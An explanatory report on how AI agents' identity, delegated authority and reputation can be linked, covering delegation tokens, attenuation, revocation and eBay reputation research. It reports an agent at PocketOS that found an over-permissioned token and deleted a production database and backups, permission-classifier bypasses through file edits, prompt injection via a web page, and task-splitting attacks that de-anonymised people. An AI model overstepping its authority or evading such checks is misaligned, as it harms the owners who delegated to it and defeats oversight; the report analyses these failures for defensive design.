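# Linking AI agents' identity, delegated authority and standing

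## How identity, authority and standing fit together

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for someone. Agents read files, call other services and buy goods, and some deal with parties that have never met them or their owners. A stranger who receives an agent's request needs to know which agent sent it, what its owner allows it to do and how it has behaved before. Engineers developed separate tools for these needs: certificates and logins for identity, permission systems for authority, and ratings for past conduct. When these tools are linked, an agent's conduct in one dealing affects what it may do in the next.

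For example, a bicycle workshop might let a purchasing agent order spare parts for up to 500 euros per order. The agent finds a supplier the workshop has never dealt with and asks for brake pads worth 80 euros, payable by invoice after delivery. Cryptography can show the supplier who sent the request and what the workshop allowed. But to decide whether to ship, the supplier must also predict whether anyone will pay. That requires evidence of past conduct, which the supplier does not have at a first meeting.

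The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has put this case off for now. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a NIST project on agents inside enterprises and left "external agents from untrusted sources" for possible later work. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

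### The basic terms

The workshop is the agent's principal, meaning the person, organisation or other agent on whose behalf it acts. The supplier is the relying party, which must decide whether to accept the agent's request. Usage varies, and NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity warns that many of its terms lack a single, consistent definition.

An agent's identity rests on a pair of cryptographic keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. The agent uses the private key to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. A signature alone does not identify the agent, so the agent also needs an identity credential, which is a signed statement that lets others check which agent holds a given key and who vouches for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global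 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire and that the agent cannot transfer. They should let counterparties verify whom they are dealing with, let investigators attribute actions afterwards, and help people intervene when an agent malfunctions.

The meaning of "the same agent" is less clear. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous copies. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) counts the model version, tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner as parts of a deployed agent's identity. If the workshop replaces the language model but keeps the key, the supplier still sees the same customer, though the agent may behave differently.

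Authentication establishes who an agent is, while authorization determines whether it may take a particular action. The supplier can identify the purchasing agent with certainty and still have no reason to accept its order for 5,000 euros.

Authority comes from delegation, in which a principal permits an agent to act within stated limits. The scope of a delegation is the set of actions, resources, amounts and dates it covers, in this example orders of bicycle parts for up to 500 euros each until the end of the year. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes delegation, which gives an agent a temporary right to act, from ownership, which ties the agent to the human responsible for it.

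Attenuation is the rule that an agent can pass on no more authority than it has. If the purchasing agent hires a second agent to order tyres, it can give that agent a limit of 200 euros but not 600. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, requires attenuation at each step of a chain of delegations.

Revocation withdraws a credential or delegation before it expires. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that nobody can take back information a recipient already has.

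Reputation is the shared record of an agent's past conduct, or a summary computed from it. Standing is the position that a record gives the agent with a particular party. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly distinguishes reputation, a public and verifiable history, from trust, a private threshold that depends on the task. An agent with a good reputation may therefore have enough standing to order brake pads on invoice but not electric motors.

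### Permission without names

*Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) argued that ordinary certificates established a person's identity, when what mattered was whether that person had the authority to do what they requested. A certificate of that period tied a public key to a person's name. Developers then had to build into each application a way to look up the name in the application's own database, find what that person was allowed to do, and compare this with the request.

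PolicyMaker, a system by Blaze and colleagues, tied keys directly to permitted actions. They called this field trust management. In one of their examples, a key may sign purchase orders for up to $500 alone, or up to $5,000 if another authorized key countersigns. The seller doesn't need to know who holds the key. Each party also sets its own policy on whose credentials to accept, so no worldwide authority is needed.

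In PolicyMaker, a further credential could only add to what a key was allowed to do, so a bad delivery could not reduce a key's permissions unless someone revoked a credential or rewrote the local policy. A record of conduct also has to be attached to something lasting, which must at least be a key that the agent cannot easily discard, though not necessarily a name.

### One purchase in seven steps

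1. Prove identity. The supplier sends the agent a random number it has never used before. The agent signs it, and the supplier checks the signature against the public key in the agent's credential. Because the number is new, an eavesdropper cannot reuse an old signature.

2. Show the delegation. The agent presents the workshop's signed grant, for instance as a delegation token of the kind that *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes. The supplier checks that the workshop signed it, that it refers to this agent's key, and that it has neither expired nor lost its validity through revocation.

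3. Check the request. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) sets the requirement that a system validate every action against the agent's own identity and the authority it holds at the time of the request. Valid documents may not be enough for this. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which hands the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits and together they buy two. Their remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before it buys, with the check and the reservation as one indivisible step. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) reserves amounts in this way against both per-transaction and total limits. The supplier also applies its own rules for an agent of this standing.

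4. Act. The supplier accepts the order and ships the pads. Permission can change between the check and the act. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, cites a case from the security organisation OWASP in which a procurement agent obtains authorization for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase goes ahead on the old token. Shajari's answer is to number each version of an agent's authority. An order approved under version 41 fails if version 42 is in force when it reaches the point of execution. He has tested this only with simulated trades at a local gateway.

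5. Record the outcome. An interaction record is stored evidence of what happened in one dealing. For the brake pads it would contain the signed order, the proof of delivery and the date of payment.

6. Update standing. The supplier adds the new record to any older ones. It may compute a trust score, a number that it uses to predict the agent's conduct, or it may simply count unpaid invoices. If it shares the record, the agent's reputation changes as well, and other suppliers can take it into account.

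7. Adjust permissions. The supplier decides what the agent may order next time and on what terms. Some systems sort agents into authorization levels, which are ordered grades of permission. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight for agents with little trust, and lighter supervision for those with a strong reputation.

The first four steps are ordinary access control. A shop with a rating page already does the fifth and perhaps the sixth. Without the seventh, the agent's record is only information that people may or may not read.

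### Two limits with two owners

Let D be the set of requests that the principal's delegation covers. Let s be the agent's standing with a relying party, and R(s) the set of requests that the relying party accepts from an agent at that standing. A request q passes only if it lies in both sets:

q ∈ D ∩ R(s)

If each set is a cap on the value of an order, an order can be worth no more than the smaller of the two caps. In general, the sets restrict more than value. For example, the workshop may restrict the kind of goods while the supplier restricts the terms of payment, and a request has to satisfy both.

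Standing appears in R(s) but not in D. A good record can therefore widen what the supplier accepts, but only the workshop can change the delegation. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) has a formal rule that only a new grant from the user may raise the ceiling the user has set, whatever the evidence of the agent's competence or track record. Below that ceiling, the agent's active authority can fall without restriction but rise only on evidence. Shajari's model has the same ceiling. It also takes the resource owner's policy, which is close to R(s), as a separate input, but a single control system combines that policy with the principal's limit. A workshop and an unknown supplier usually share no such system.

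The supplier should not be able to change D. Ten paid invoices give the supplier evidence that it will be paid, but they give the workshop no evidence that the agent buys the right parts at sensible prices. The supplier also profits from larger orders, so if its ratings could raise the agent's spending limit, it could rate the agent highly to increase its own sales.

This creates two feedback loops. The supplier widens or narrows R(s) based on its experience with the agent. The workshop reviews the agent's purchases and issues a new delegation or revokes the old one. The loops use different evidence, and R(s) and the delegation need not change together.

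Automatic cuts are easier to defend than automatic increases. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that a sudden drop in an agent's reputation should invalidate its active tokens throughout a chain of delegations. A principal can agree to this rule in advance, so that D shrinks without a new decision. An automatic increase is riskier because the agent may be able to produce the evidence that triggers it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* concedes that its own test of evidence has this weakness. If an agent does produce such evidence, the fixed ceiling limits the loss.

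A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows what happens when the two owners disagree. Users had delegated shopping on Amazon to Perplexity's Assistant, but Amazon had not agreed to this. Amazon alleged that the Assistant broke its terms of service and did not identify itself as an AI agent. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a district court barred the Assistant in March 2026, and an appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. The appeals court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking statutes it had invoked. The court left contract claims open and tied its reasoning to the Assistant's design, in which all traffic passes through the user's machine. A shop may therefore have to enforce its R(s) through its terms of service and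 technical controls, and rules specific to agents are of little use if the shop cannot tell an agent from a human customer.

### A good delivery and a bad one

Suppose the supplier lets an unknown agent order up to 100 euros' worth on invoice, raises the limit to 300 after one paid invoice and to 800 after ten, and lowers it to 50 after a serious failure. This pattern resembles ordinary trade credit.

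| Situation | Workshop's cap (D) | Supplier's cap, R(s) | Largest order that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first order | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| After one good delivery | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| After ten good deliveries | 500 | 800 | 500 |
| After the eleventh goes wrong | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| After the workshop's own review | 200 | 50 | 50 |

The order for 80 euros passes. The pads arrive, the workshop pays on time, and an order for 250 euros that the supplier would have refused a week earlier now goes through. After ten good deliveries, the agent asks for wheels worth 600 euros. The supplier would accept that order from a customer of this standing, but the request fails because the workshop has not authorized it, and only the workshop can do so.

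On the eleventh order, the agent picks brake discs of the wrong size, the workshop refuses the parcel, and the invoice stays unpaid. The supplier cuts its limit for the agent to 50 euros. The workshop's delegation still allows 500, and the agent can use it with another supplier, which will see an unknown customer with valid credentials unless the first supplier has shared its record. The workshop then investigates and lowers its own limit to 200. This changes nothing with the first supplier, whose limit is already lower, but it may restrict the agent's orders from others.

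If the supplier had shipped the wrong discs, the workshop would also have refused the parcel. A record that contains only "delivery refused" would then lower the agent's standing for the supplier's mistake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a related problem, in which a reliable agent loses reputation by carrying out a malicious instruction, and calls for audits that distinguish the agent's failures from its principal's bad instructions. For the brake discs, the signed order and the delivery note would show whose mistake it was.

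Good records need the same scrutiny. An agent can build one by accepting only easy, low-risk work, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes, and ten small orders are weak evidence of how it will handle a large one. Records are also open to fraud. In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to gain influence, such as a dozen invented suppliers that all praise the same purchasing agent. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. The supplier's rules create an incentive to do this, because an agent with a bad record may order up to 50 euros' worth of goods and a newcomer up to 100. The agent can get the higher limit by using a new key, unless the supplier also checks which workshop it acts for.

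## Signed delegation from a person to an agent

A supplier that wants to know which workshop an agent acts for needs a grant whose origin it can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes issuing such grants by extending two standards that websites already use, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another, for example so that a calendar service can read the user's itinerary from an airline. The access can continue while the user is offline. OpenID Connect adds a login. The user signs in at an OpenID Provider, such as Google, which issues a signed statement about the user that other services accept.

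### The three tokens

The user signs in at the provider, registers the agent there and then issues it a delegation. An AI company could handle the registration in the background when a user creates a new assistant. A service that deals with the agent can check three tokens.

| Token | Contents | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about the user, as in an ordinary login | The OpenID Provider signs it |
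| Agent-ID token | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its capabilities, limitations and links to other AI systems | The user registers the agent with the provider, and the agent's owner controls its keys |
| Delegation token | What the agent may do, when the grant expires or where to check for revocation, and references to the other two tokens | The user signs it |

The proposal is less explicit about who signs the Agent-ID token than about who signs the other two. The delegation token ties all three together through references, which can be hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the data. Someone who copies the workshop's delegation token cannot attach it to a different agent, because that agent's token produces a different hash.

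Suppose the workshop's owner has signed a delegation token for bicycle parts up to 500 euros per order. The supplier verifies the provider's signature on the owner's ID token and confirms the agent's registration. It hashes both tokens and compares the results with the hashes in the delegation token. It then checks the delegation's signature, validity and scope. To check the owner's signature, the supplier needs the owner's public key, and people who log in with a password don't normally have one. The proposal allows verification through the provider, so the provider would presumably have to vouch for this key.

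Details about the agent can matter as much as its permissions. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full records, including a video assessment, but the agent can process only text. The doctor overlooks a standard caveat in the agent's output and risks basing treatment on incomplete evidence. If the agent's credentials had stated its limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

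A signed scope may also help in a legal dispute. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an act that a third party reasonably believed the agent had permission to perform, even if the principal never gave that permission. A supplier that can read the scope's limit has less reason to believe the agent may exceed it.

The user may have to sign in separately for each service the agent uses. An agent could skip this and present its delegation token directly, but the service would lose some assurance that the token is fresh. The provider can also track which services an agent visits. Verifiable credentials, a W3C standard for signed claims, would reduce this tracking and let an agent disclose only what a service needs. However, developers would have to rebuild functions such as token renewal and revocation, which OpenID Connect already supports well.

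Shops currently use much weaker checks than signed delegation. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a snippet of text in their web requests, and Amazon recently blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, which does not send one. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals* compares the snippet to giving one's name at an unmonitored door. Any program can send the same text, so it doesn't prove who runs the agent or who authorized it.

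### From plain language to access rules

A workshop owner might tell an agent to order whatever the repairs need but nothing extravagant. Ordinary software cannot enforce that instruction. South and his co-authors therefore focus on resources, such as files, tools and accounts, because a system can list them and block access to them regardless of the language model's output. Users can still describe tasks in plain language, but those descriptions serve only as guidance.

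In the paper's example, a user lets an agent read and write in the directories about "projectAlpha" but not open folders with financial data. A language model converts this instruction into a formal policy, for instance in XACML, a standard language for access rules. The policy lists the projectAlpha resources and denies access to "financials2023". The user then corrects and approves the policy, and conventional software enforces it.

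The user's instruction excluded financial folders in general, but the policy names only one. If someone later creates "financials2024" inside the project directory, the agent's access will depend on how the model wrote the rule for that directory. The paper calls this contextual drift, meaning that old instructions no longer fit new resources or tasks.

The model can also make mistakes when it first translates the user's instructions into a policy. Terms such as "sensitive data" have different meanings in different settings, and a user may miss an error in a long policy. An attacker can try to insert instructions that make the model write a broader policy than the user wanted. The paper recommends human review but leaves the accuracy of the translation for future work.

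Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites an evaluation of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The system had a false negative rate of 81 percent in deliberately ambiguous scenarios, and 36.8 percent of state-changing actions bypassed its classifier through file edits. Tallam also describes PAuth, which uses the task description to work out which tool calls each service should expect. PAuth therefore checks each call against the task, whereas a general permission for a tool would cover many tasks. In its developers' tests, PAuth completed every harmless task and raised a warning in every injected attack.

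Limits on an agent's authority have to be enforced outside its instructions, as a failure at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, shows. In spring 2026, a coding agent at the company deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. According to Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026), the agent had explicit safety rules, but after a credential mismatch, it found a token with enough permissions to carry out the deletion. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation, as IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports.

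Asking the user to confirm each action would have helped in that case, but people who receive many such requests start to approve them without reading. In August 2026, NIST warned against overusing human approvals, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. A Japanese account of the same NIST post, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, describes an alternative called a "flight plan", in which the user approves a range of actions in advance and the system stops the agent if it leaves that range.

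### A chain of three agents

Suppose the workshop's purchasing agent hires a tyre agent, which in turn hires a third agent to place a single order at a warehouse.

| Grant | Goods | Limit per order | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop to purchasing agent | Bicycle parts | 500 euros | Until 31 December |
| Purchasing agent to tyre agent | Tyres | 200 euros | Until 31 October |
| Tyre agent to warehouse agent | Tyres from one warehouse | 80 euros | 24 hours |

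Each agent signs the grant it issues and attaches the earlier ones. The warehouse agent has only the authority that all three grants share, so it can spend at most 80 euros. If the tyre agent instead wrote 600 euros into the last grant, a supplier that checked the whole chain would apply the lowest limit, 200 euros, or reject the chain. A supplier that checked only the last grant would accept an order for 600 euros.

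Tallam describes Prakash's token format for such chains, in which each agent can add a block of restrictions but cannot remove earlier ones. Prakash's implementations verified a token in 0.049 milliseconds and rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Checking the signatures and limits in a chain is therefore fast, at least in a prototype.

Agents from different organisations may have no common names for their resources. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a project-management agent requests financial data from an accounting agent and describes its limits in plain English. The accounting agent replies with a precise version, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, which the user or the first agent approves. Both sides can log the approved version as a rule, but the accounting agent, or the system it runs on, still has to enforce it.

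Suppose the purchasing agent revokes the tyre agent's grant. The warehouse agent still holds a grant with a valid signature and up to 24 hours left. A supplier will discover the revocation only if it checks every grant in the chain.

Short expiry times reduce the number of these checks, but they work poorly with fast agents. An agent that performs ten actions per second with a token valid for 60 seconds could perform up to 600 more after a revocation. Tallam cites a proposal by Parakhin to limit the number of actions instead. After n actions, the agent must confirm its authority again, so it can perform at most n unauthorized actions, however fast it works. Parakhin reports 120 times fewer unauthorized operations than with expiry times. The gain would be small for an agent that places one tyre order a day.

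Attenuation does not prevent the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing authority that it legitimately holds. The warehouse agent, which has a limit of 80 euros, might send the workshop's payments agent a request to pay an invoice for 3,000 euros. The payments agent is allowed to transfer up to 5,000 euros, and it accepts the request because it comes from another of the workshop's agents. The money moves under the payments agent's own authority, so nobody has widened a grant. Auth0 describes the same problem with a finance bot that follows instructions from a less privileged agent because both are internal.

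The payments agent can avoid this by applying the limits of whoever made the request. It would then refuse, because the requester's limit is 80 euros. Checking the requester's limits doesn't help if a malicious web page causes the purchasing agent itself to order 400 euros' worth of unwanted pumps. The request comes from the right agent and is within its limit, so every check of the delegation succeeds. A narrower scope would reduce the loss.

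### Open problems in longer chains

*AI Identity*, an April 2026 review of about 80 sources, concludes that OAuth 2.0 handles a single delegation well but not a chain. It found no deployed standard for verifying delegation through several agents. OAuth also lacks support for some asynchronous requests across organisations, and its scopes do not match agents' capabilities. The OpenID Foundation has proposed flows that ask a person for consent through a separate channel, but the review considers these too slow for autonomous agents.

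The review lists five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. Two directly concern delegation chains. A service cannot verify whether an action matches what the principal meant, and no one can reliably hold the parties accountable after repeated delegation. The other three concern the integrity of an agent's identity, the enforcement of governance and the sustainability of the systems in operation. The review argues that more engineering alone will not solve any of these problems.

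Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, adds that if two agents are each allowed to read a different dataset, a third agent can combine their results and reveal something that neither dataset contained. In one study that Tallam cites, language-model agents with web search linked anonymized interviews to particular people by dividing the work into steps that each looked harmless. In another, an attack that split requests in a similar way succeeded 71 percent of the time across 14 business scenarios. Each agent in such a chain can stay within its grant, so checking signatures and attenuation would not detect the problem.

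The prototypes Tallam describes suggest that *AI Identity* is too pessimistic about part of the problem. Engineers can verify a delegation chain quickly and make revocation take effect sooner, although services still have to adopt a common format. Engineers have no comparable method for deciding whether the principal would have allowed a combined result. A valid chain also does not establish who should take the blame when a sub-agent fails.

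### What an identity has to bind

A record of paid invoices helps a supplier only if whatever produced the record will also act next time. A key alone is weak evidence of this, because its owner can copy it, sell it or use it with different software. *AI Identity* distinguishes between a model, a configured agent, a running process and a delegated authority. A record could be attached to any of these, or to the operator.

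| A record attached to | Can show | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A key | That a holder of the same key signed each order | A new owner or new software |
| The operator | Whether the responsible firm pays and corrects mistakes | Which of its agents made a mistake |
| The model | How the model behaves across many deployments | The effect of prompts and tools |
| The model, prompt and tools | How this particular configuration behaves | Conduct under earlier configurations |
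| A running process | What one copy did during one task | Anything after the process ends |

Many organisations do not yet separate their agents. Some run several agents on the same API key, a secret code that gives programs access to a service, so those agents also share a record. *AI Identity* cites figures of 45.6 percent for organisations that use shared keys and only 21.9 percent for those that treat agents as independent identities.

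Giving each agent its own key does not identify the principal. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports an example from a webinar by Indicio, which sells digital credentials. Sarah gives a household assistant her airline login to watch fares, and one night it spends 120,000 of her air miles. Her husband may have asked about a flight, or an intruder may have taken over the account. A separate key for the assistant would show the airline which agent acted, but not who gave the order.

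Standards groups are still discussing which of these things to identify. In a NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked respondents what metadata an agent's identity needs. At a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, engineers discussed whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, uses this discussion to argue that different purposes require different information, and that some do not require the agent's identity.

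*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* proposes a binding between user, code and responsibility to support a record of conduct. In the brake disc case, such a binding could connect the order to the workshop, the software version that chose the discs and whoever has to pay for the mistake. But code alone does not determine an agent's behaviour, because the agent's prompt and tools can change while the code stays the same. *AI Identity* also notes that a model can produce different outputs from identical inputs.

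Updates make the choice harder. Suppose the purchasing agent has ten paid invoices and the workshop then replaces the agent's language model. If the agent keeps its name and record, the supplier offers 800 euros of credit to a model that has never placed an order. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for cases where an agent's capabilities change while its levels of trust and authorization stay the same (Biometric Update, *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*). But if every update creates a new identity, a reliable agent loses its record with each small correction, and an unreliable one can escape its record by updating.

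The supplier could keep one identifier for the workshop and another for each version of the agent. If the workshop changed models, its payment history would carry over, because the workshop would still pay the bills. The agent's record of choosing the right parts would start again, or at least count for less.

With the delegation token from 2025, whether a model update requires a new grant depends on how the token refers to the agent. If it contains a hash of an Agent-ID token that states the model version, an honestly reported update changes the hash and the user has to sign a new grant. If it refers only to a permanent identifier, the old grant continues to work. In both cases the service depends on the operator to report the change. A model card, the usual public description of a model, doesn't cryptographically guarantee that the operator runs the model it describes. Certificates for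 running processes can show that a trusted process is making the request, but not what it will do next.

### NIST's tenets and the limits of identity

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October 2026, sets out ten principles for consumer and enterprise use. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and call for a record of its actions that it cannot alter.

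NIST treats the confused deputy problem as requiring several of these measures at once. In the case of the 3,000-euro invoice, delegation would show the payments agent whose request it is handling, and least privilege would limit what it could pay. Keeping the policy outside the language model, with fixed rules for access decisions, would stop a persuasive message from changing the decision. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

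Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the web's new identity layer will let a site learn who is visiting but not whether to let them in. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) similarly argues that sites need to know about visitors' intent and behaviour, because they want some bots and do not want some humans. This is a fair criticism of identity checks on their own.

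Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and Tools for Humanity, which issues credentials that prove a user is human, later proposed Trusted Agent Delegation, which uses identity as the basis for reputation and accountability. In an example reported by Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*, an assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices one client guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which also shuts out the other three. If the bank could tell the clients apart, it could act against one and continue to build a history with the others.

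The proposal lets a website choose between four levels of identification according to risk:

- no information about the user;
- an identifier for one session;
- a stable identifier for an account;
- an identifier that follows the user across services, such as a government ID.

When a site reports an abusive user, the company that operates the agent must act against that user. Otherwise the site may have to block the agent for everyone.

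This answers the objection only partly, because a newcomer still has no history. The identifiers that make a history possible also make people easier to track. Flanagan warns that records of agents' requests could show what someone wanted and under what constraints, such as that they needed a flight suited to a medical condition and wanted to hide a job interview from their employer. Both companies also sell products that would benefit from the framework, and they gave no timetable for implementing it.

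### No path from outcomes back to the grant

The delegation token can include an address where services log what the agent does. The workshop would then have a record of who acted, under which grant and with what result. Under the proposal, services should "respond appropriately to anomalies", but it does not define a response or a rule for changing the agent's standing or scope based on the outcome.

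The token therefore permits the same orders after ten good deliveries as after the wrong brake discs. The owner can read the log, revoke the token and sign a new one, but the protocol gives no guidance on when to do so.

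## Online markets, file sharing and open source

Designers of online markets and file-sharing networks developed rules for scoring participants on their records, and some agent networks now reuse these rules. Open-source projects use a less formal system, in which maintainers give more access to people who contribute good work.

### An established seller and seven new ones

On eBay, buyers usually pay before they receive the goods, so they take most of the risk. After the sale, each side can rate the other as positive, neutral or negative. In the early 2000s, the auction page showed a seller's net score, which was the number of users who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones.

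Sellers with high scores tended to get better prices, but they may also have had better goods or written better descriptions. To separate these effects, *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) used a controlled experiment with real auctions. Co-author John Swanson was a vintage postcard dealer with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new seller accounts and put together 200 pairs of postcard lots, matched by subject and value. A random draw decided which lot in each pair he would sell under his established name and which under a new account. The two lots went on sale in different weeks, with the same starting price, shipping cost and service. The analysis left out two pairs because Swanson had accidentally given them unequal starting prices.

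The established account sold 63 percent of its lots, and the new accounts sold 56 percent of theirs. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1 percent more to the established seller. The estimate was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.044), but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from just below zero to somewhat under 20 percent.

Some of this difference may have come from Swanson's regular customers. People who had already left him feedback accounted for 24 percent of the pairings of bidder and lot under his own name, but 11 percent under the new names. Resnick and colleagues could not rule out that these customers' own experience with him, rather than his public score, explained some or all of the premium.

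In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each. Swanson then listed 35 more matched pairs. The accounts with clean records sold 16 lots and those with negative ratings sold 14, and prices did not measurably differ. The sample was small, and buyers did have good reason to care about such ratings. In eBay data from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7 percent of their sales if they had no earlier ones, and on 2.5 percent if they had one.

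The researchers suspected that most buyers looked only at the net score, which one negative rating barely changed, and not at the detailed record. A later study they cite found that the percentage of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay displayed it in 2003. A record can influence a relying party's decision only if that party sees the relevant part.

The new accounts could list the same goods as the established one, but their lack of a record affected what buyers would pay. Similarly, a supplier might deal with an unknown agent, but on worse terms.

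### Why newcomers have to pay

An eBay seller with a bad record can register again and start with no record. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) used game theory to study what happens when people can change their names for free. In their model, members of a large community are paired at random in each round, and each can see everything the other has done under their current name. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything.

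The table compares the gains over two rounds for a member who considers cheating once, assuming that everyone this member meets is established and follows the community's rules.

| Rules of the community | Cooperate twice | Cheat once, then cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent names, and others cheat a known cheat for one round | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Free names, and others trust newcomers | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
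| Free names, and others cheat newcomers for one round | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

With permanent names, a member gains 1 by cheating and loses 2 in the next round. If members can change names freely and newcomers are trusted, a cheat can avoid the punishment by taking a new name. A cheat who did this every round would gain 2 each time, while honest members would gain 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile only if newcomers are treated worse than established members, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues".

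Honest newcomers are penalized too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. Suppose a tenth of the members leave after each round, so the average member stays for ten rounds. With permanent names and full cooperation, a member gains 10 over a lifetime. With free names, established members need to exploit newcomers in about 58 percent of meetings between the two to deter cheating. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 and the established member gains only 1, so the community loses 1. The average lifetime gain falls to about 9.5.

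The community could instead trust newcomers unless someone had cheated in the previous round. But in a large community, someone will make a mistake or behave maliciously in almost every round, so newcomers would still be distrusted nearly all the time. Friedman and Resnick prove that when mistakes are rare but the community is large, no stable arrangement does appreciably better than dues.

In the model, having newcomers pay established members is more efficient than having them start with low-value dealings. The bicycle supplier, which gives an unknown agent a limit of 100 euros, could instead accept larger orders at a higher price. The agent would then pay its dues to the supplier through the surcharge, and no useful trade would be lost. However, every dealing in the model has the same value. A real supplier needs the limit as well as the surcharge, because one large unpaid order could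 cost more than many surcharges bring in.

An entry fee is another form of dues, but it works badly when some members are much richer than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich members feel the loss of money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee would have to exceed 100 to cancel a rich member's gain of 1 from cheating. Poor members gain only about 10 from a lifetime of honest participation, so they would not join.

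Friedman and Resnick therefore proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks each person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for a given community. It uses a blind signature to sign the pseudonym without seeing it. Other members can then punish bad conduct without learning who the offender is, and they can trust newcomers because nobody can get a second certified pseudonym. For AI agents, the certificate would have to be tied to the principal, since one firm can create any number of agents.

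### Counting successes and failures

The beta rule turns a record into a trust score:

score = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

The rule first treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely for a participant. It then updates this assumption with the participant's record, and the score is the resulting estimate of the chance that their next dealing will succeed. The table applies the rule to records like those in the eBay experiment.

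| Record | Net score | Beta score |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 12 positive | 12 | 13/14 = 0.93 |
| 12 positive, 1 negative | 11 | 13/15 = 0.87 |
| 2,000 positive, 1 negative | 1,999 | 2,001/2,003 = 0.999 |

One negative rating clearly affects a short record but barely affects a long one. This agrees with the 1999 data, in which an earlier complaint predicted trouble for sellers with few ratings but made no detectable difference for sellers with 500 or more positive ratings.

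The scores are too pessimistic for eBay, though. With 12 positive ratings and no negative ones, the rule gives a 7 percent chance of failure, about ten times the rate for comparable sellers in the 1999 data. An operator could correct this by starting each account with 99 imaginary successes and 1 imaginary failure, which would give newcomers a more accurate score of 0.99. But a seller whose first deal failed would drop to 99/101, or 0.98, and could get back to 0.99 by registering again, so the correction would bring back the problem of free names.

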